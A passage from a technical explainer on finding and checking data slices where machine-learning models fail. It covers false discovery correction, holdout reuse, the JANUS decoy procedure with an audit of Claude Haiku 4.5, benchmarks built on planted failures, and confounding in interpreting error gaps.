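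FairTree corrects for the attributes compared at each split, but after several real splits, each new branch adds its own risk of a false split. Correcting for multiple tests also does not distinguish a cause from something correlated with it. In one simulation, an essay-marking model penalised a topic that boys and girls chose at different rates. FairTree always found a difference, but it identified the topic as the source only 66% of the time.

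### Whether to correct exploratory work

The usual argument against strict correction is that missing a real failure may do more harm than following a false lead. An engineer who follows a false lead loses an afternoon, whereas a hospital that never learns that its model fails on patients without chest drains may harm them. Hämäläinen and Webb observe that people often prefer to limit the FDR in exploratory research because false discoveries are less serious there. Similarly, Cherian and Candès limit the family-wise error rate when they certify that a model is adequate for a group, but only the FDR when they flag a group as a possible problem, because a false flag does less damage than a false certificate.

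Whether the argument holds depends on the number of slices. Suppose that checking a lead takes one hour and missing a real failure wastes 100 hours. A lead is then worth checking if it has more than a 1% chance of being real. Suppose also that each slice has 50 examples, and that the true error rate is 30% on ten slices and 10% on the rest. Without correction, 1,000 slices produce about 34 leads, of which 28% are real, so all are worth checking. With 147,350 slices, there are about 3,600 leads and only 0.3% are real, so checking them all would take more time than it saved.

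An analyst can also loosen a correction instead of dropping it. For the ten p-values above, Benjamini–Hochberg selects five slices at an FDR of 5%, six at 20% and eight at 50%. A team willing to waste half its checks could reasonably choose 50%, and it would still know roughly what share of false findings to expect. An uncorrected list gives no such estimate, and the students in the shopping and sleep experiment showed how readily people take exploratory patterns for reliable findings.

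A model may do badly on a slice even if the result is not statistically significant after strict correction, especially if the slice is small. People may misread such a result as evidence that the model is safe. Telling a hospital that the model is safe for the patients in a slice would be justified only if the upper bound on its error rate for them were acceptably low.

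## Checking a proposed subset on new data

A slice that looks bad in the data that a program searched may look ordinary in data it never saw. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a check in three steps:

1. Divide the data into an exploratory part and a holdout.
2. Search the exploratory part by any method and select *k* slices.
3. Test only those *k* slices on the holdout, correcting for *k* tests.

Like descriptions written by a language model, each slice's definition has to stay fixed from the third step on, including details such as the age range or the minimum match score.

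A slice that ranked high because of bad luck is no more likely than any other to be unlucky again in the holdout. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 10% of examples everywhere, and the worst of 1,000 slices had 13 errors in 50. Another 50 examples from that slice would contain five errors on average. The holdout therefore removes the selection effect of the search, even if nobody recorded how many slices were searched. But an analyst who tests ten slices with no real problem at the 5% level still has a 40% chance of wrongly confirming at least one, and reporting only the worst of the ten again exaggerates its error rate, though by less.

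In their experiments with SubROC, Siegl and colleagues split their data into four equal parts. They trained the model on the first, searched for slices in the second, tested those slices for significance on the third and evaluated the results on the fourth. The fourth part is useful because slices that pass the test tend to look worse in the test data, by chance, than they really are. In a dataset of 690 rows, though, each part has only about 170.

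The two parts also need to be independent. The chest X-ray dataset that Yu and colleagues used has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. A random split of the images would put images from many patients in both parts, so a pattern peculiar to a few patients could pass the check. Splitting by patient avoids this.

### Giving a cluster a rule for membership

A description such as "married, no capital gains" can be applied directly to new data, but a cluster may be only a list of examples, in which case somebody has to supply a rule for deciding which new examples belong. MCSD returns such a list, so Yu and colleagues used their trained classifier to select the 1% or 5% of test examples that it rated most likely to belong. In one test on online comments, the model being analysed recognised 61.2% of all toxic comments but only 25.2% of the toxic comments that the classifier selected.

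The rule for assigning new examples to the subset must not depend on whether the model misclassified them. A rule that accepts only misclassified photographs of zebras with people will give an error rate of 100% on any dataset. Domino's mixture model uses predictions to form its slices, but an analyst can assign new photographs to slices by their embeddings alone, leaving out the factors for the label and the prediction. Using embeddings alone doesn't help if the question is whether two clusters differ in their activations, because of the circularity that Gao and colleagues demonstrated.

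A successful check supports the rule that defines the slice, but people's description of the slice may not match that rule. Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from all toxic comments, and it described the first ten as detailed discussions that defended marginalised groups. The team read the comments and largely agreed. But the 25.2% figure applies to the comments that the classifier selected, and the model might do better or worse on other toxic comments that fit the description.

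### Why a holdout wears out

Suppose a slice fails on the holdout, so the analyst adjusts its age range and tests it on the same holdout again. The new range depends partly on the holdout, which makes the second check weaker than the first. After enough rounds, the holdout is no better for confirming a slice than the data used to find it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random yes/no labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples equally into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst took the 500 attributes most correlated with the label in the training set, kept those with a large enough correlation in the same direction in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets. Although the analyst used the holdout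 only to discard attributes, this inflated the holdout accuracy, because the remaining attributes were those that happened to correlate with the label in both sets.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. For each average that the analyst asks about, it compares the figure from the training set with the figure from the holdout:

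- If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training figure.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the analyst learns very little about the holdout data as long as the training figures are about right, and can therefore ask very many questions. A question counts against the budget only when its training figure is misleading. In simulation, an analyst using Thresholdout no longer mistook noise for a good classifier.

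This method is hard to apply to slices. Its guarantee covers averages over the whole dataset, and a slice with 1% of the examples can contribute at most 0.01 to the overall error rate. With the experiment's threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout would almost never detect that such a slice's error rate was exaggerated. Applying it within each slice leaves far fewer examples, and the theorem requires about 14 million holdout examples for 100 questions, a budget of ten, and a 95% probability that all answers are accurate to within 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with looser settings, but the proof does not cover them.

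They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, in which the holdout gives only yes/no answers and closes after a set number of failures. Twenty such answers can form about a million sequences, and each could lead the analyst to a different next slice. If the holdout closes at the second failure, at most 211 sequences are possible, so a Bonferroni correction for 211 tests would cover whichever slice comes next. The method suits an analyst whose proposals mostly pass. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that also returns only yes/no answers, intended for confirming findings before publication. Using fresh data for every round would avoid the problem altogether, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

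### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* introduces JANUS, a procedure that screens descriptors before they are tested on the holdout. It needs a list of descriptors defined without looking at the errors in either half of the data. JANUS calculates each descriptor's lift on the exploratory half, then creates decoys by picking descriptors at random and shuffling their yes/no values among the examples. A decoy has as many yeses as the original, but any lift it shows is due to chance.

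For any cut-off on the size of the lift, in either direction, JANUS estimates:

share of false discoveries = (*L* / *K*) × decoys that reach the cut-off / real descriptors that reach it

Here *L* is the number of real descriptors and *K* is the number of decoys. If no real descriptor reaches the cut-off, the program divides by 1. Suppose 12 of 200 decoys and six of ten real descriptors have a lift of at least 25 points. Then 6% of the ten real descriptors, or 0.6, would be expected to reach that level by chance, so the estimated share is 0.6 / 6, or 10%.

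JANUS chooses the lowest cut-off with an estimated share of at most 10%, then uses the holdout to check the descriptors that reach it. It confirms a descriptor if both groups have enough examples and the lift has the same sign as before and a size of at least 10 points.

The team audited Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. They wrote the first set, which is about linked tables of staff, projects and codes. The second, MuSiQue, contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The third, LongBench v2, contains multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the team used only the shorter ones.

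| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Wrong answers | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| Descriptors / decoys | 10 / 200 | 7 / 100 | 41 / 100 |
| Confirmed descriptors | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rates in SliceLine's groups | 88–95% | 55–57% | 85–93% |

SliceLine's groups on MuSiQue are less striking than they look, since the model was wrong on 44% of all the questions. These were the six confirmed descriptors:

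| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift, exploratory half | Lift, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
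| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Needed rows late in the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The first five amount to one finding, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers had included long chains to make the questions harder, and the model often stopped early and returned a key from an intermediate table. Confirming a slice doesn't show that its other conditions matter. Questions with a long chain and running text had an error rate of 57.5%, lower than the 65% for long chains in general. The slice's lift is still positive because most questions outside it had short chains.

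How the data happened to be split also affected the results. When the team repeated the analysis with 200 different splits, JANUS confirmed the long chain every time, but the combination of three conditions only 132 times.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of the 34 descriptors had a lift of at least 10 points in the exploratory half, but only one exceeded 95% of the decoys. Questions about documents dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, with a p-value of 0.008 if tested alone. In the holdout, their error rate was only 5 points lower, and JANUS rejected the descriptor. The drop is consistent with the selection effect, though a real difference may remain. One of the three conditions that define SliceLine's group with a 93% error rate, from the same benchmark, is that the document is not dense with names.

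### False reports and missed differences

To measure false reports, the team shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that every finding was false. For comparison, they also selected descriptors with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 10% and applied the same holdout check:

| Chance of at least one false finding | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS, before the holdout | 11.0% | 9.9% | 23.0% |
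| JANUS, after the holdout | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, before the holdout | 5.4% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, after the holdout | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because 100 decoys are too few for 41 descriptors. Even if no descriptor has a real effect, the largest lift among all 141 will belong to one of the 41 descriptors, not a decoy, about 29% of the time. No decoy then matches that lift, so the estimated share of false discoveries is zero. In a similar simulation, using 1,000 decoys reduced the chance of a false confirmed finding from 8.4% to 3.7%.

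On the real errors, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six descriptors for the linked tables and none for the benchmarks. The paper claims no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg and says that JANUS does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. There seems to be little reason to prefer the decoys when exact p-values are available.

The team then simulated data in which one descriptor really did raise the error rate, from 40% to a higher figure:

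| Real difference | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

These are the chances that JANUS would confirm the descriptor. For the chance to reach 80%, the difference must be about 36 or 37 points with the sample sizes of the first two audits, and about 46 or 47 points with that of LongBench v2. Finding nothing on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model has no weak spots there. A positive result on LongBench v2 would also have been doubtful, because a false finding was several times more likely than confirmation of a real 10-point difference.

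The paper lists further limits. JANUS cannot find a failure that nobody proposed, and an association it confirms may not be causal. Shuffling each descriptor separately ignores which properties occur together. The experiments use only one model and small samples. The simulations assume independent descriptors that each apply to half the examples, so they provide little evidence about rare slices.

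### How many examples a check needs

An analyst can work out in advance whether a check has a reasonable chance of success. To detect a difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number *a* depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The number *b* depends on the power, the probability of detecting the difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For error rates of 20% and 10%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests raises *a* to 4.06, which triples the result:

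| Number of tests | 20% against 10% | 15% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 680 |
| 10 | 330 | 1,160 |
| 100 | 470 | 1,620 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,090 |

Halving the difference to be detected increases the number of examples needed by more than going from one test to 1,000 does. A single test of 20% against 10% needs only about 125 examples in the slice if the comparison group is much larger, as it is when the program compares a slice with all other data.

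Splitting the data doesn't always save examples. If ten of 1,000 slices go on to the holdout, each needs 330 examples there, or about 660 in the whole dataset if the split is equal. Testing all 1,000 slices on all the data needs only 600 per slice. With the 147,350 slices of the earlier table, testing everything would need about 880, so splitting needs fewer. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes recovering some of the power lost in a split by cross-fitting, which uses each part of the data in turn for searching and testing. This is valid if the search is stable. A search that returns only the worst slice may not be, because a few examples can change which slice that is.

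A minimum difference like the one in JANUS changes how many holdout questions are needed. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured difference reaches 10 points only about half the time, however large the holdout. For a true difference of 20 points above a 40% error rate, the planning formula in *Measurement Under Selection* gives about 70 holdout questions if half of them have the property and 360 if one in twenty does. These figures cover only the holdout check, and the descriptor must also pass the screening.

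### Shrinking the estimates for small slices

Often there are not enough examples for a proper check, but the analyst still has to decide which slices to pursue. Shrinkage moves each slice's error rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the slice is small:

shrunken rate = (errors in the slice + *m* × overall error rate) / (examples in the slice + *m*)

The effect is the same as adding *m* imaginary examples with an average error rate. With an overall rate of 10% and *m* at 50, three slices change places:

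| Slice | Measured error rate | Shrunken error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 10 examples | 50% | 16.7% |
| 13 errors in 50 examples | 26% | 18.0% |
| 100 errors in 500 examples | 20% | 19.1% |

The right *m* depends on how much the slices' true error rates differ. Suppose many slices of 50 examples have error rates with a standard deviation of 6 points. Chance accounts for 4.2 points, as in the earlier example. Because variances add, the true rates must have a standard deviation of about √(6² − 4.2²), or 4.3 points, which corresponds to an *m* of about 50. If the rates vary no more than expected by chance, *m* becomes very large and every estimate is close to 10%, as it should be for a model that is equally good on all slices.

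Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can badly understate the exceptional failures that the search is meant to find. If the model really is wrong on half of the first group, the shrunken estimate of 16.7% is far too low. The shrunken rates are useful for deciding which slices to investigate first, but a low rate is a poor reason to dismiss a slice where failure would be dangerous.

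### Collecting examples that fit the description

For a rare slice, the analyst can search for more examples instead of sampling at random. If snow appears in 1% of a carmaker's photographs, it would take about 20,000 random photographs to get 200 with snow. An analyst who searches for snow directly would label 200 photographs that show it and perhaps 200 that don't.

The people who collect the new photographs should work from the written description and keep every photograph that fits it, including those the model gets right. Johnson and colleagues used images that fit a description to test what people had concluded from slices. The snowy photographs and the others should come from similar sources. If the snowy ones come from a website and the others from the company's own cameras, the camera could explain the difference in the model's performance.

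Yu and colleagues repaired models through targeted data collection, which they simulated for the hair-colour model by moving photographs that matched its two slices, one of which was blond men, from the validation data into the training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when the same number of random photographs was used. This suggests that the slices reflected a real weakness, but checking the original model would have required measuring its error rate on new photographs of blond men before retraining.

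An analyst can also generate examples, for instance by editing snow into existing photographs and running the model on both versions. Only the pairs on which the model gets exactly one version right show a difference. If there are 30 such pairs and the model gets the snowy version wrong in 25, the p-value is about 0.0003. The editing itself may have caused the errors, though, since generated snow can leave traces that real snow doesn't. Using the same program to make a harmless edit to the same photographs, such as changing the pattern of clouds, would show how many errors come from the editing.

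## How often proposed subsets are right

Checking a proposed slice on new data shows whether that one proposal is right. To measure how often a method's proposals are right, researchers need models with known failures, which they usually create by planting the failures themselves. They can then calculate the method's discovery rate, the share of planted failures it finds, and its false discovery rate, the share of its proposals that are wrong. Most benchmarks measure only how well a method finds the planted failures.

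### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases to evaluate Domino, which clusters embeddings together with the model's errors. Each case has a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one slice where the model's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. The data are photographs in 984 cases, chest X-rays in 221 and recordings of brain activity in 30. The team created the weak slices in three ways:

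- **Rare examples:** they removed most examples of a subclass, leaving it at 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Correlation:** they chose examples so that the label went together with something else, such as birds with sky. The model then tends to fail on birds without sky and on sky without birds.
- **Wrong labels:** they mislabelled 1% to 30% of a subclass.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. The main measure was precision@10, which uses only the proposal closest to each planted slice. Additional meaningless proposals therefore don't lower a method's score, and the benchmark doesn't report a false discovery rate.

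In one respect, the 36% figure may be too low, because a trained model can have other weaknesses that nobody labelled, and Domino may have returned some of those instead. The team therefore also simulated models that were right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% or 80% of the time elsewhere, with the remaining errors scattered at random. Domino often scored higher on these simulated models.

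A much simpler method beat Domino's clustering on the correlation slices in photographs. It groups examples by correct label and prediction, so all the birds the model missed end up together. If the model relies on sky to recognise birds, most of the birds in that group will have no sky behind them, and clustering can add little.

Domino named slices correctly less than half the time. For photographs, its first choice of word was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of cases with rare examples, 41% with correlations and 39% with wrong labels. The right word was among its first ten choices in 49% to 57% of cases.

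### From drawings to photographs

Researchers can measure false discoveries only if they know every failure a model has. Plumb and colleagues made this possible with SpotCheck, a program that generates simple drawings of coloured shapes. They trained models to decide whether a drawing contained a square, but gave them wrong labels for every training drawing with a certain combination of features. The models became almost always wrong on drawings with that combination and about 99% accurate on the rest.

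The team made 100 such models with one to three planted failures each, and let every method propose up to ten groups. A proposal counted as correct if at least 80% of its drawings belonged to one planted failure. A method counted as finding a failure if its correct proposals together covered at least 80% of that failure's drawings.

They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. One model, for example, had to detect animals, and the planted failures were zebras and elephants with people. Some models did not learn all the intended failures, so the team used only the 65 of 90 that did. They also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

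| Method | Failures found in drawings | False proposals in drawings | Failures found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the looser thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the failures in photographs. Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because CLIP's embeddings suit photographs better than drawings.

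The false discovery rates are low, but the calculation is lenient. It excludes any model for which the method found nothing, and it counts proposals only as far down the list as needed to reach the method's discovery rate. Someone who read all ten proposals could find more false ones. The rates also increased as the number of planted failures rose from one to three, and Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's benchmark had only one per model.

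There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because the models also have weaknesses that nobody planted. A proposed subset such as "cats on sofas" could therefore be a mistake or a real discovery. To count the false proposals, the team would have had to list every group of photographs that a person could describe and measure the model's accuracy on each.

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted failures differ from natural ones, but there are reasons to think that planted ones are easier to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drawings belong to a planted failure, and the model gets nearly all 50 wrong and about 10 of the others. More than 80% of its errors then come from the planted group. A model with a natural weakness might be wrong on 30% of a slice of that size and 10% of everything else. Only 15 of its 110 errors would then fall inside the slice, so a method that looks for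 concentrations of errors would have a much weaker signal. Wrong training labels may also teach the model to represent the planted group differently, which would help methods that use the model's activations.

A planted failure can also differ from what the researchers intended. A model they trained to fail on zebras might fail only on herds of zebras, which could lower its accuracy on zebras enough to pass their check. A method that correctly identified the herds might then get no credit because it left out most of the zebras.

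### Scores on newer benchmarks

The *CB-SLICE* evaluation, published in 2026, used four datasets with two known problem groups each. These are the precision@10 scores for concept bottleneck models that learned to recognise the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Dataset | Known problem groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
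| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that are not red, pairs of 2s | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Spotlight found 79% of the failures in the SpotCheck drawings but almost none in this test. Domino's results also vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it had a perfect score on Waterbirds but scored only 0.24 to 0.27 on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings.

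CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it clusters only errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 birds appear on the wrong background, and the model is wrong on 40% of those and 2% of the rest. It then makes 20 errors on mismatched birds and 19 on other birds. Ten errors picked at random would include about five mismatched birds, whereas ten photographs picked at random would usually include one or none.

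*CB-SLICE* also reports the share of all members of the best-matching slice that belong to the known group. This share was 66% to 95% for CB-SLICE and 2% to 58% for Domino, whose slices can include correct predictions. On CelebA, about a third of the members of CB-SLICE's best-matching slices were outside the group.

The evaluation does not score slices that match no known group, so it cannot give a false discovery rate. The team only looked at examples of these slices. In one, the model kept reading a 3 on the right-hand side as a 2 and got the sum wrong. That slice is probably a real discovery, but the team did not count how many other unmatched slices were equally convincing.

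### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues checked the conclusions that people drew from slices when the model's failures were natural rather than planted. They trained an ordinary model to recognise objects in COCO photographs, then made 20 slices with Domino, 20 with PlaneSpot and 20 by picking errors at random. Every photograph in a slice contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or a train.

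Fifteen students with some background in machine learning looked at 12 slices each. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs and described the group on which they thought the model did badly. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description and labelled up to 40 of them. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 descriptions and left out the other 44.

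They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, but the order of the three stayed the same at every threshold the team tried. People were right 35% of the time with random errors, perhaps because someone who looks at twenty missed giraffes may well notice that many are small or half hidden.

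The standard errors for these percentages are about the size expected if the answers were independent, but three people described each slice and each person described twelve, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 were checked, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share for all 180 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 44 unchecked descriptions were correct, to 63%, if all of them were.

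Under the 20-point threshold, a real gap of 15 points counts as incorrect, though a gap of that size could be serious. Some chance findings also exceed the threshold. If the model recognises 70% of giraffes, including 70% of those that fit a description, a sample of 15 matching photographs will show a gap of more than 20 points about 6% of the time.

Coherence was a weak guide to whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from those tools. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the tools favour errors, as in the example of zebras with people.

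All three viewers gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For one slice, for example, they all concluded that the model missed broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices. Domino's 73% therefore depends on who interprets the slices as well as on the method.

Later user studies have measured other things. In a test reported in *HiBug2*, all four participants preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor for coherence, coverage, usefulness and user experience, but the test did not measure whether they drew correct conclusions. Neither did the sessions in which 13 data scientists tried Divisi. The best direct evidence is therefore probably still the 2023 study, which involved one model and 15 students.

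### A real gap with the wrong explanation

A model can do worse on every photograph that fits a description even when the described property is not the reason. Wrong labels in the evaluation data are one possible cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention street signs labelled by people from another country, and medical images labelled using rules that work for only one type of scanner.

Suppose a yes/no model is right 90% of the time everywhere, but 20% of the labels in one slice are wrong, regardless of what the model predicts. Among 100 examples from the slice, 18 of the 90 correct predictions will look wrong, and 2 of the 10 wrong ones will look right. The measured error rate is 26%, compared with 10% where the labels are correct. A holdout with the same labelling problem would show the same gap.

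As with a tagger's mistakes, an expert can check by relabelling a sample, preferably without seeing the model's answers. Relabelling only the 26 apparent errors would find eight real errors but miss the other two, making the model look slightly better than it is.

The examples in a slice may also be harder for some other reason. Take a carmaker whose model misses more stop signs in snow. In this invented dataset, most of the snowy photographs happen to show distant signs:

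| | Snow: photographs | Snow: errors | No snow: photographs | No snow: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant signs | 150 | 60 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Near signs | 50 | 5 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| All signs | 200 | 65 (32.5%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

The overall gap is 15 points, with a p-value of about 0.000003, so it would remain significant after a correction for testing thousands of slices. But among signs at the same distance, snow makes no difference. The model still misses a third of the signs in snowy photographs, which matters for driving in snow, but adding training photographs of distant signs would probably help more than adding ones of near signs in snow.

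Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that gaps of this kind can appear even when a model is as good as its inputs allow. Suppose everyone in group A has a 10% risk of getting a disease, while in group B half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk. If a model has to answer yes or no, its best answer is "no" for everybody, and it will be wrong for 10% of group A and 25% of group B. No model could close that gap without better information about the people in group B.

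Reweighting the whole population to have the same mix as a group shows how much of the gap between their error rates is explained by the difference in mix. For example, among all 1,000 photographs of stop signs, the error rate is 40% for distant signs and 10% for near ones. Three quarters of the snowy photographs show distant signs. With that mix, the whole dataset would have an error rate of 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. This equals the error rate in snow, so distance accounts for the whole gap.

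Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census survey data, comparing groups by race and ethnicity. Differences in the model's inputs explained more of the gaps between groups in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding each person's group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the relationship between the original inputs and enrolment differed between groups, which reweighting the inputs cannot correct.

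An adjusted gap of zero does not prove that the model is sound. The model may miss distant signs because its developers trained it on too few of them. They could fix that problem, but the gap in the example would still disappear after adjusting for distance. Adjusting for the wrong thing can also hide a real effect. If snow lowers the contrast and low contrast causes errors, comparing photographs with equal contrast will make snow look harmless. If all the snowy photographs showed distant signs and all the others showed near ones, the two groups would have no distances in common at which to compare them.

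### When one attribute stands in for another

A property that nobody recorded or thought of may cause the errors. For example, all the snowy photographs might come from one test car whose camera has a scratched lens. "Snow" would then pick out the right photographs in this dataset but misdescribe the model's weakness.

Automatically generated names for slices can also be wrong. For one CelebA slice of women that the model misclassified, Domino suggested "man" and Bias-to-Text suggested "native". CB-SLICE avoids such guesses by using the model's own concepts. For its slice of landbirds on water, a name like "water background" would have left out the birds' size, which the model got wrong.

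Each explanation for the missed stop signs predicts a different result when the analyst changes one thing and keeps the others fixed:

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel a sample of errors and correct predictions | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Distance | Compare signs at the same distance, with and without snow | The gap disappears |
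| One camera | Photograph snow with other cameras, and clear weather with that camera | The errors follow the camera |
| Snow | Add snow to photographs or remove it, changing nothing else | The errors follow the snow |

More than one of these may be true. Snow might cause errors only on distant signs, for instance, so it is worth adding snow to near and distant signs separately. With a concept bottleneck model, an analyst can change a concept instead of the image, for example by setting "medium size" to absent and checking whether the model then recognises the landbird.

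*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that diagnoses and repairs models for text, images and sound. The program treats a link between a property and errors as weaker evidence than the result of a controlled change. An AI agent proposes up to three hypotheses about a failure and specifies a statistical test for each before running it. The program then marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.

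The team tested each hypothesis on the same examples that had suggested it, so a "supported" verdict is weaker evidence than confirmation on new data. Fewer hypotheses passed in pilot runs with separate data. The team attributes this to small samples, which is plausible, but false hypotheses would also have lowered the pass rate.

They also found that a repair can work even when the explanation behind it is unsupported. Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, correctly answered 43.0% of the questions in a test of audio understanding. Of the program's three hypotheses about the model's errors, one was refuted and two were inconclusive. The program still tried making the model verify its answer before committing to it, and accuracy on new questions rose to 60.2%, with 30 answers corrected and eight made worse. Similarly, training on more snowy photographs could reduce the carmaker's errors simply because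 most of those photographs show distant signs.
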